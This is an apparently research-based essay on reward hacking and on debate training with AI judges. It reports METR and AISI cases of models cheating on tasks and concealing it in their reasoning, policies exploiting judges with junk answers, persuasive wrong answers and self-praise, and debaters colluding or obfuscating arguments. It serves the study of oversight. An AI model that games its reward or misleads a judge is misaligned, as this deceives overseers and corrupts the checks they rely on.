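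Someone still has to find the fault. METR used two methods to look for reward hacking in runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores found three cases and an AI monitor found four, but only two cases were found by both methods. Asking the model afterwards is even less reliable. Models in the AISI tests described their rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time. In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning showed no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, The Decoder reports.

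Disagreement over what counts as cheating can greatly change a measurement. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rises from 11.3 hours to 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating, and to more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and its range for the 71-hour estimate is 13 to 11,400 hours. A program scored every run, but people still had to decide what the scores meant.

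### You get what you measure

Reward hacking is a crude case of a more general gap between what people can measure and what they want. This gap exists even when no system tampers with a test. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI, described it in the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, under the heading "You get what you measure". Trial and error works very well for goals that people can measure quickly. A system can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works. It cannot learn in the same way to help Bob work out whether Alice would be good for the country, because there is no quick way to measure success. Christiano worried that machine learning would make society much better at pursuing measurable goals, such as lowering the number of reported crimes, while its ability to pursue the real ones lagged behind.

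Wahi gives the gap a formal definition. Let R be the reward the developer intends, R̂ the reward that training uses, and J(π) and Ĵ(π) their average values under a policy π. If both use the same scale, the gap is

g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π)

A large gap between R̂ and R is harmless if it is the same for every answer, because R̂ then ranks answers correctly and raising one raises the other. The gap does harm when R̂ overrates particular outputs that the policy can produce. Over-optimisation is then the stage at which Ĵ rises while J falls. An exact measurement helps only if it ranks answers in the order the developer wants, and a test suite that runs perfectly can still rank a brittle program above a sound one.

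The gap may also favor AI capability research over safety research. METR points out that capability research has clear measures, such as how fast a program runs, while safety research mostly lacks them. Agents that exploit whatever they are scored on could therefore automate capability research sooner.

There is an older argument, based on all this, that human feedback is safer than automated objectives. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, describes the simplest plausible approach to alignment as having people evaluate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. Some safety researchers worked on human feedback partly because developers might otherwise train models to predict text, win games and prove theorems, and hope that a clever enough model would turn out to be helpful. They wanted to move laboratories away from such easy rewards,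 though many of them thought that human feedback alone would eventually fail too. One difficulty Christiano lists is that consequences are hard to evaluate, and another is that a model might behave well until it can do harm too quickly for anyone to correct.

The argument for human raters is strongest where nobody can write down the goal in advance, because a person who reads an agent's work can object to a harm that no test anticipated. It is weaker where the check closely matches the goal and a reader can be misled, as with a long formal proof or a program with thorough hidden tests. Even there, a correct check does not guarantee that the skill carries over to new problems. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the gap between training and validation reward was larger with checkable rewards than with an AI judge.

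### Three rewards compared

Checkable rewards, AI judges and debate training fail in different places, and they leave people different work.

| | Checkable reward | AI judge | Debate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reward is based on | Test results, a matching final answer or the final state of a task | The judge's reading of the answer, often against a rubric | The judge's verdict after a critic has argued against the answer |
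| What it leaves out | Anything nobody wrote a check for, including how the agent got the result | Errors the judge cannot recognise, and facts it does not have | Errors the critic does not find or cannot make the judge accept |
| How an error would show | Scores that are implausibly high, failures on new tests, or edits to the scoring files | Verdicts that drift away from known answers or expert opinion, often with no other sign | Wins for answers that later prove wrong, or defeats for right ones |
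| What a person still does | Chooses tasks, writes and protects the checks, reads a sample of runs | Writes the rubric, tests the judge on known cases, audits verdicts | Sets the rules and the judge's instructions, audits arguments as well as verdicts |

The row on how errors show favours checkable rewards, at least while the hacks are crude. Altered scoring files leave evidence that a developer can search for, whereas a judge's mistaken approvals look like its correct ones. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The precision with which the system identified defects did not change, which the judge's scores alone would not have shown. The system revised only its prompt, not the model's weights, but training could reinforce the same trick.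 Many of the tasks that developers give to AI judges have no separate measure of correctness, and a critic rewarded for finding what the judge would miss is supposed to help with those tasks.

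## Two views of debate: a replacement for human raters, or the same danger

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed debate training to help human judges with questions too hard for them to judge alone. Researchers at Google DeepMind now use a version with an AI judge, which they see as a form of supervision that can keep up with models in a way human raters cannot. This version is also reinforcement learning with an automated reward, so the argument that such training is dangerous may apply to it in full.

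### The game

In the 2018 paper, two copies of a model, Alice and Bob, receive the same question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum. Because the debaters share weights, improving one improves the other. After training, the developer can drop the debate and use only the model's opening answer.

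In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii midway, because a debater that abandons its argument loses.

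Alice and Bob may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues thought researchers would have to test in each setting. If the assumption holds, they hoped training would approach an equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone, and that both debaters would then tell the truth as convincingly as they could.

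### Why a weak judge might be enough

Suppose an answer rests on four claims, each of which rests on four more, and so on for five levels. The last level has 4⁵ = 1,024 claims, each simple enough for the judge to check. If exactly one is false, a judge who checks one at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

In a debate, the opponent chooses which claim to examine. If the answer is wrong but the four claims supporting it would together imply it, at least one of them is false. An opponent that knows which one is false picks it. The other debater must then defend that claim with four more, at least one of which is false, and after five choices the debate reaches a single false statement that the judge can recognise. If all 1,024 claims at the bottom level are true, no series of choices leads to a false one. Either way, the judge reads 20 claims and has to check one.

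Similarly, an amateur Go player can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score when the game ends. One game between strong players is therefore evidence about all the games they might have played.

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise by replacing the human judge with a program, H. The program must reach its verdict in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can settle only questions that are easy to answer directly. If one debater supplies an answer x, H can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as whether a timetable without clashes exists. If a second debater replies with a criticism y, H can settle questions of the form

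∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, there is some answer x to the question q such that the judge still accepts x whatever criticism y the opponent makes. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and lets the same judge settle harder questions. When the number of turns may grow as a power of the question's length, optimal play settles every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. These include working out perfect play in any game with a limited number of moves.

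Counting prime numbers shows how debate can reduce the judge's work. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2^20). If a debater claims 82,026, the opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, where the true figures are 43,390 and 38,635. If the debater's two counts add up to 82,026, at least one of them is wrong. The opponent picks a wrong half, the debater splits it again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime. The judge only has to check the addition and test whether that number is prime.

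The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the researchers who proved it called it an analogy. They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. When it saw six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When one program argued for the true digit and another for a false one, taking turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9%, or to 74.4% if the second program did not have to commit to one false digit in advance. Both programs chose pixels by searching ahead, with full access to the judge, and neither could lie about a pixel, whereas debaters that use language can lie about almost anything.

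### A critic that keeps pace

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind share the worry of people who think this training is dangerous. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless the developer adds something to prevent it. They think adding a critic could prevent this.

A critic that runs on the policy's own weights keeps up with the policy during training, while a frozen judge falls further behind. This is why Kenton and colleagues expect debate to keep working longer than remedies such as updating a reward model during training or limiting how much the policy can change. If a coding agent learns to rewrite the tests it is supposed to pass, the critic should be able to notice any trick the agent could think of, so the judge only has to understand the accusation and doesn't have to discover the trick.

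On this view, people write the rules and audit the results, and the developer deploys only the proposer's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not require the critic to be honest. They compare it to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and they consider a debate to be working correctly even if the critic lies, as long as the proposer's answers improve.

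Some theory supports the hope that debate favors the correct answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines one player's payoff as the probability that the judge accepts and the other's as 1 minus that probability, as Google DeepMind does. For any question with a suitable debate protocol, the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time. The result does not establish which questions have such a protocol or whether training would find the winning strategy.

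Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, said on a podcast about AI safety research (Filan, 2021) that she thought the prospects for any kind of human supervision looked poor if people didn't favour the truth at least slightly when two evenly matched debaters argued.

### Winning is still the reward

The opposing view is that debate carries the same danger. Even with a critic, the judge's verdict decides the reward, and an AI judge still lets training run without human raters. The critic is a second player that is also learning what persuades the judge. Kenton and colleagues themselves think that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the developer restricts the players.

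Brandes's essay *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* does not discuss debate, but its objection applies to debate training on hard problems, since that training makes the underlying model more capable. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would end up about as strong as models trained with no safety measures, so that developers would have no reason to avoid debate, but for Brandes that strength would be a fault.

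Irving accepted part of the objection in a 2022 conversation with Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*. A method that lets people's weak judgements train a strong system also makes the system more capable, and Irving agreed that this risked speeding up AI development. He defended the work by arguing that people need ways to understand what stronger systems are doing by the time those systems exist. That defence works only if debate improves supervision more than it improves the system's ability, and the more specific objections give reasons to doubt this.

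### Training a model to persuade

Irving and colleagues concede that training a model to be as convincing as possible sounds similar to training it to deceive. People tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe, so a debater that opens with a popular falsehood might win whatever its opponent says. They suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or teaching them, but leave open whether people judge well enough for debate to work.

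Barnes tested this with people in the debaters' roles. Debaters who knew some physics were told to play strategically and argued about physics problems before judges who knew little. When debaters could write whatever they liked, the dishonest one could evade objections in many ways, such as by claiming that an objection had been about something else. In a problem about icebergs melting in water, the dishonest debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air bubble inside it in one part of the argument, and only the ice in another.

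Changes to the rules dealt with several of these tricks. When the debaters are models, a developer can save a copy of a debater at the moment it makes a statement and question the copy later. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't pick whichever meaning of "the iceberg" has since become convenient. It must either commit to one meaning or answer inconsistently. To stop a debater from dragging the argument into side issues, the experimenters deducted a small part of its score each time it chose which claim to examine next. An honest debater earns the points back by reaching the real flaw, while a dishonest one keeps losing points without finding any.

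Some evidence suggests that hearing two sides argue helps human judges. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser arguing alone, and they had a better sense of when they were right. Akbir Khan, Dan Valentine and John Hughes found much the same with AI debaters prompted to be persuasive. But prompting a model is much weaker than training it against a judge for thousands of steps, and according to the talk, its own result covers only one kind of task.

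Newer designs have also dropped a protection in the 2018 game, which let a debater who faced a correct answer agree with it. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* proposes making each debater argue for one of two sides and training it on the judge's confidence in its answer, so one debater is often arguing for something false. Google DeepMind's critic can likewise earn reward against a correct answer only by misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues tried telling the critic to confirm correct solutions, but they did not change the reward formula, so training would still favour critics that ignored the instruction.

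Irving thinks human judges should be able to speak during a debate, so they can ask questions and reveal what they have misunderstood. Filan objected that this would give a manipulative debater useful information about the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe if the only protection against a malicious debater was its poor understanding of people. He wanted safety to come from the rules, under which honest play should win even against an opponent who knows the judge well.

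### The last word

The critic reads the proposer's answer before writing its criticism, while the proposer has to anticipate any criticism when writing its answer. Kenton and colleagues think this gives the critic a clear advantage with their judge. In early runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

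They point out that some advantage for the critic may be useful, because it forces the proposer to be overwhelmingly convincing. The arithmetic of GRPO partly supports this. Suppose the critic usually wins, so that two right answers to a problem earn 0.25 each and two wrong ones earn 0. GRPO normalizes rewards within the group, so the right answers still get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, just as if the right answers had earned 1. A harsh critic therefore does no harm as long as right answers lose slightly less often than wrong ones. If every answer earns 0, the proposer learns nothing. If the small differences in reward reflect only how forcefully the critic happened to write, normalization turns that noise into a full-sized update.

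For the original game, Irving and colleagues proposed having both debaters speak at once, playing each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving the disadvantaged side extra points, as in Go. These remedies suit debaters with the same role better than a proposer and a critic. Kenton and colleagues instead limited the critic to 150 words. They also tried adding a third turn in which the proposer answers the criticism, which gives the proposer the last word. The word limit kept the game balanced, but it may also keep the critic from explaining subtle flaws, which are the ones debate is most needed to expose.

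### Collusion

Debate gives the judge useful information only if both sides try to win. Two copies of one model might instead cooperate, with the critic keeping quiet about flaws in the proposer's answers. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, and rejected it. Nobody has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, so the two could both lie and agree on a consistent story. With opposed rewards, at least one side loses reward by cooperating.

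In Google DeepMind's training, the program can sample several criticisms of the same answer and compare their rewards. Suppose the answer is wrong, three criticisms contain nothing useful and earn 0.25 each, and a fourth names the error and earns 1. Under GRPO the fourth has an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training reinforces naming the error. If none of the four names the error, they all earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers use the term exploration hacking when a model avoids, during training, behaviour that would be rewarded.

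Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that already misaligned debaters could easily collude to fool the judge. They rely on starting with models that aren't misaligned, and on training that keeps discouraging cooperation. This is plausible for a model early in its training, but then debate can't be the reason the starting model is trustworthy. The 2018 paper also suggests letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which would make deliberate lies trivial to detect but would help only a critic that is trying to win.

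Irving and colleagues also worried about a capable debater breaking into the program that runs the debate, so that both sides win every time. They noted that the other debater could win honestly by reporting the attempt, but were uneasy about depending on that.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

This is the most serious objection to the theory, because it applies even when the judge is careful and the critic does its best. The 1,024-claim example assumed that the critic knows which claim is false. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe "obfuscated arguments", in which neither debater knows where the errors are. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, but the argument is so large, and its errors so few, that nobody can find them.

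Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two primes. Finding the two primes is extremely hard, but a quick test shows that they exist. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but saying which would require knowing something about where the factors lie, and answering such questions repeatedly would amount to finding them.

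Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater's case is a short proof that the quick test works, and the debater could explain to the judge that any mistake in it would be far easier to find than the factors of RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano think less conspicuous arguments are the real problem, and they show how to construct them in formal logic.

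Suppose a debater must defend a false statement F. The debater picks an unrelated statement A, which both sides think is about 50% likely to be true, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it does not imply F, and if A is false, the first claim is false. The debater can split each claim in two again, using a new uncertain statement each time, and exactly one of the resulting claims is always false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, as many as in the earlier tree, and one is false. But now the critic doesn't know where to look. Following one path to the bottom finds the error once in 1,024 debates, and checking 100 of the final claims finds it about 10% of the time.

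The judge sees a long argument in which almost every step holds up when checked. One debater says the steps are sound, and the other says one of them is probably wrong but can't say which. An honest debater with a long, correct argument faces the same accusation from a dishonest opponent. The honest arguments in the physics debates were long too. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and judges would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to rule correctly.

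This also weakens the 2018 theorem. Barnes and Christiano argue that once the debaters have realistic computing power, debate can be trusted only for questions in a much smaller class, called MA. These are roughly the questions for which a debater could write out the whole argument and a judge could check it using some random sampling. Debate was meant to cover arguments too long to write out, but for questions in MA the developer might as well ask for the whole argument.

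Barnes told Filan that the team thought it could produce such arguments for all the physics questions it was studying, but that it had not tested this systematically and other people need not be convinced. The honest debater could try to persuade the judge that the opponent's argument has the suspicious structure. But an expert often recognizes that structure by a feeling gained from many similar problems, and debate is bad at conveying that kind of knowledge. In a later comment, Barnes suggested that the structure itself might help, because an obfuscated argument has to spread its chance of error thinly over many claims, and in many subjects people might be able to show that this is hard to do. Theorists have since designed protocols meant to defeat such arguments, though each depends on its own assumptions.

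### How much of the danger argument carries over

The danger argument starts from the claim that human raters act as a brake, and debate with human judges keeps part of that brake. Under the 2018 plan, people judge some debates and a model that predicts their verdicts judges most of the rest. Barnes expected developers to update this model as the debates changed, and people would limit how often they could do so, as in RLHF. Debate could also make human judging practical for long tasks. At the reading speed assumed earlier, a person would need about 34 hours to read 512 exchanges of 1,000 words each, compared with 25,600 hours for 512 full agent records. A frozen AI judge provides no such brake, even with a critic added.

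The next premise, that every automated reward differs somewhere from what the developer wanted, also applies to both kinds of debate. Human judges have biases, and a model that predicts their verdicts will copy many of them. The critic should remove some of these differences, such as rewards for wrong answers that look right, but it creates a new one by teaching the policy to make right answers look wrong.

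The critic is mainly meant to keep longer training from leading to more exploitation. The policy would otherwise keep improving against a fixed judge, but a critic can use whatever the policy learns about hiding errors to expose them. This should hold whether the judge is a person or a model. Google DeepMind's experiments suggest that the approach can work on competition mathematics when the criticisms are short. But the critic improves against the same judge, so the approach depends on honest criticism remaining more persuasive than dishonest criticism as both get better, which would not happen with obfuscated arguments.

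Debate does little to address the concern that training turns rewarded behaviour into general aims when a model is learning to plan and no longer mainly imitates people. Debaters benefit from anticipating objections several turns ahead, so debate rewards planning at least as much as solving problems alone does. In Google DeepMind's setup, both players also reason in private text that neither the judge nor the opponent reads, and the judge rules only on the final answer. This setup therefore doesn't address Brandes's worry that a model's reasoning may stop reflecting how it reached its answer. Kenton and colleagues hope to prevent bad aims from forming by rewarding fewer tricks. But the critic learns to sway the judge whether or not it is right. Because it shares weights with the proposer, discarding its text at deployment doesn't remove what it learned. Only experiments can show whether this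 habit spreads from the critic to the proposer.

The last claim is that people see too little of the training to notice a problem. A human judge sees the debates as they happen, and a short exchange that points to a specific flaw is easier to audit than a long record. With an AI judge, people see the debates only if they choose to look, and a critic that may lie can't be relied on to point out what matters. Irving and colleagues list some warning signs that don't require knowing the right answers, such as judges who still change their minds after the last statement, or a debater that suddenly starts winning whenever it speaks first. They note that these signs would miss a model that could escape control by manipulating a person just once.

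## How soon an AI judge is fooled

Debate training gives the policy an opponent because a judge working alone tends to fail under long training. A small calculation shows how the time to failure depends on a few quantities, and why a short run may give no warning.

### A worked example

Suppose 60% of a policy's answers are correct, 39% are plainly wrong and 1% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers, 30% of the plainly wrong ones and 98% of the persuasive ones. The judge looks useful, since it accepts only 32% of all wrong answers.

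In an idealised form of reinforcement learning, each step changes the log-odds between two kinds of answer, A and B, by the learning rate times the difference in how often the judge accepts them. After t steps,

log(p_A / p_B) = its starting value + 0.1 × t × (a_A − a_B)

Here p is the share of the policy's answers that are of a given kind, a is the fraction of that kind the judge accepts, and 0.1 is the learning rate. The judge's acceptance rate is 0.50 higher for correct answers than for plainly wrong ones, so the odds of a correct answer over a plainly wrong one grow by about 5% per step. The rate is 0.18 higher for persuasive answers than for correct ones, so the odds of a persuasive answer over a correct one grow by about 1.8% per step.

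| Step | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 61% |
| 69 | 93% | 2% | 5% | 80% |
| 150 | 80% | under 0.1% | 20% | 84% |
| 227 | 50% | under 0.1% | 50% | 89% |
| 300 | 21% | under 0.1% | 79% | 94% |

At first, training mostly removes plainly wrong answers, and accuracy peaks near 93% around step 69. By then few of those answers are left, but persuasive wrong answers keep becoming more common relative to correct ones, and accuracy falls to 50% around step 227. The judge's acceptance rate rises throughout, from 0.61 to 0.80 to 0.89, so the reward doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall.

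Now suppose that people give the verdicts, with the same error rates, and the budget for ratings runs out at step 70. Accuracy has risen from 60% to 93% and approval has risen with it, so the developer concludes that the reward works. By then persuasive answers are three-quarters of the remaining wrong ones, up from one in forty at the start, but they are only about 5% of all answers and are easy to miss. If the developer then switches to an AI judge with the same error rates and trains for 300 steps, four answers in five will be wrong. The reward was just as flawed with human raters, but the budget ended the run before the flaw mattered, so the success of the short run is little evidence that a longer one would work.

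Making the persuasive answers rarer delays the fall in accuracy only a little. If they started at 0.01% of answers instead of 1%, accuracy would still fall to 50% at around step 483. How often the judge accepts them matters far more. If it accepted 81% of persuasive answers instead of 98%, accuracy would not fall to 50% until about step 4,100, and if it accepted fewer than 80%, accuracy would never start to fall.

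A penalty on drift can hold the policy near its peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The worked example follows the same formula, so a penalty weight of 0.145 would stop it at the step-69 mixture, and a weight of 0.044 would let it drift to the step-227 mixture. To choose the weight, the developer has to know where the peak is, but Kenton and colleagues point out that without true labels a developer cannot identify the right moment to stop.

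Training can reward a trick only if the policy produces it, which the example leaves out. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this with judges that compare an answer to a reference but sometimes accept junk, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, they multiplied how often the policy produced each kind of junk by how often the judge accepted it. Policies exploited at least one kind in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first kind exploited had the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the first kind in only 6.

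These tricks appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, so Lyu and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning. Three control runs without planting showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Where exploitation occurred, it began after the policy had been rewarded for the trick between 234 and 804 times, and only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only rewarded answer in its group. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more often later displaced the first one, as persuasive answers displace correct ones in the example. Tricks of this kind are also likely to spread, since *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that a hack carries over to new questions when it is tied to the form of an answer rather than to a particular answer.

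### The 2022 measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall with learned reward models, before developers commonly used AI judges directly. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, trained a policy against those, and then scored the policy's answers with the large model. The small model's score kept climbing, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

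For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fitted the true score R:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Under the formula, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The formula is a fit to data, and Gao and colleagues warn that it probably fails very close to the starting policy.

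The true score declined more slowly when the reward model was larger. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, as it does in the worked example. The policy's size mattered much less than the researchers expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true score at almost the same distance from the starting policy, and they exploited the reward model by almost the same amount. The researchers cautioned that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and that the formula might not hold for policies that could.

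### Small policies and frozen judges

Newer experiments replace the learned reward model with a language model as judge. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with frozen judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

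In 11 pairings of policy and judge, Wang logged how often the judge accepted answers to held-out problems, and the rate rose in all of them. With a 3-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, for example, it rose from 57% to 91%. But average accuracy on those problems never rose by more than 0.04 in any pairing. With the smallest OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02. The wrong answers that judges accepted were usually fluent. In one case the policy correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41, and a 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

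Accuracy might have stayed flat because the training recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything. Wang tested this by rewarding correct answers directly. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 0.054, so the judge's reward was the reason it had stayed flat. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by 0.022, which could be chance, so its flat accuracy under the judge is only weak evidence about judges.

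The accuracy of answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which a developer could easily have taken as a sign that the policy was learning. In one pairing that Wang checked, sampled accuracy on held-out problems had risen by 0.23 at step 50, but by only 0.035 when the policy always chose its most probable next token. Training had mostly made the policy more likely to give the answer it already favoured. The early rise in the worked example is similar, because the calculation only changes how often the policy gives answers it could already give. Wang's judges were also open to exploitation from the first step, so these runs mostly show the decline without the period of real improvement that Gao and colleagues saw.

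*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found a wider gap between approval and accuracy when one model both wrote the answers and judged them. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. When the policy could reason in writing, and was right 76% to 88% of the time, the gap was only about 9 to 13 percentage points. Zhou shows that the gap can never exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so judges are most vulnerable on tasks that the policy usually fails.

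### Does a wider capability gap make it worse?

Kenton and colleagues say that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". If so, reward hacking should get worse as developers use each generation of models to grade a stronger one. Their evidence is that a weaker judge led to faster hacking. But replacing a judge with a weaker one both widens the gap between judge and policy and lowers the quality of the judge, so the experiment can't show which change sped up the hacking.

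*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) assigns each system a rating like a chess player's and estimates how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger system. When the system is rated 400 points above the overseer, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for finding backdoors in code, and it falls further against stronger systems. These estimates are for games between an overseer and the system it oversees, and do not measure how fast a policy learns to exploit a fixed judge over a training run.

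Wang designed the pairings to separate the two explanations. In nearly all of them the judge was at least as large as the policy, so if the gap between them determines how soon the judge is fooled, a judge with a larger lead should take longer to fool. A 3-billion-parameter judge 6.3 times the size of its policy was fooled after about 26 steps, while a 7-billion-parameter judge 4.9 times the size of a different policy was fooled after about 90. A second comparison that Wang had specified in advance had a similar result.

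Judges that were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled. Wang measured this ability by how often a judge scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one, and across the 12 pairings it had a correlation of −0.69 with how deeply the judge was fooled. A judge's size was a poor guide across model families. On a scale where 0 means that the judge is no worse than at the start and 1 means that it accepts every wrong answer, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy brought three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters to very different levels, with Qwen at 0.37, Llama at 0.67 and OLMo at 0.85.

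The evidence on how quickly a judge is fooled is weaker. Twelve pairings, with two to four runs each, are too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well (58.5% against 61%), so the case that worries Kenton and colleagues, a judge weaker than its policy, remains almost untested. Wang's judges also answered yes or no without reasoning first.

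Experiments can widen the gap between policy and judge by changing only the policy. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern of exploitation in policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained against one weak judge. Together with Wang's pairings, these results suggest that a weak judge is a bigger problem than a strong policy, at least for models too weak to plan around their judge.

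The two explanations are related, though. Each of the four judges that Wang paired with both policies was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the larger policy. The drop ranged from 0.012 for the best judge to 0.065 for one of the weaker ones. If this continues as policies improve, a judge that is good enough for one generation of policies will be a poor judge of the next. A capability gap could then cause harm by lowering the judge's quality, even if it had no direct effect.

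Accuracy on ordinary answers is also an incomplete measure of a judge's quality. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges, a model trained specifically to verify answers and the original model it was trained from. The trained judge was more accurate, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it accepted a lone bracket as a correct answer on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

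One of Zhou's changes made a judge much harder to fool. The judge had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. By comparison, a panel of judges from three model families still passed 55% of the wrong answers that training had produced, even though it accepted only by unanimous vote. Zhou's method works when the judge can solve the problem. A judge that can solve only two-thirds of the problems, like Google DeepMind's, would reject many correct answers to the rest if it accepted only answers that matched its own. The method also needs a task with a definite answer, which writing an essay or a web page does not have.

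### When the judge follows a rubric

A judge that follows a rubric can misjudge each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and had three leading models check whether the policy really satisfied them.

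With the weak judge on medical questions, all three models rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical mistakes were accepting an answer that met half of a two-part requirement and crediting a claim that the answer only implied. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

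When strong models graded without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge. Training had made answers more complete, which the rubric rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Even a judge that applied every criterion perfectly would not fix this, because the problem is in the rubric itself.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues planted faults in the reward to see when a policy would find them. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a normal rubric score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, praise for itself or a particular layout. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to collect the bonus while the normal score stalled or fell.

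In six of the eight settings, hacking began between step 68 (blessing phrases in medical answers) and step 478 (self-praise in a general instruction-following task). A developer who stopped every run at step 60 would have seen none. Hacking began earlier with features that already tended to appear in good answers, because training reinforced them along with the good answers, and later with features that mostly appeared in poor answers. It never appeared in the other two settings, perhaps because the policy so rarely produced the feature.

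Training with a planted fault could leave the policy worse than no training at all. On HealthBench the starting policy scored 42.8. Training without a planted fault raised the score to 47.4, while training with a planted bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

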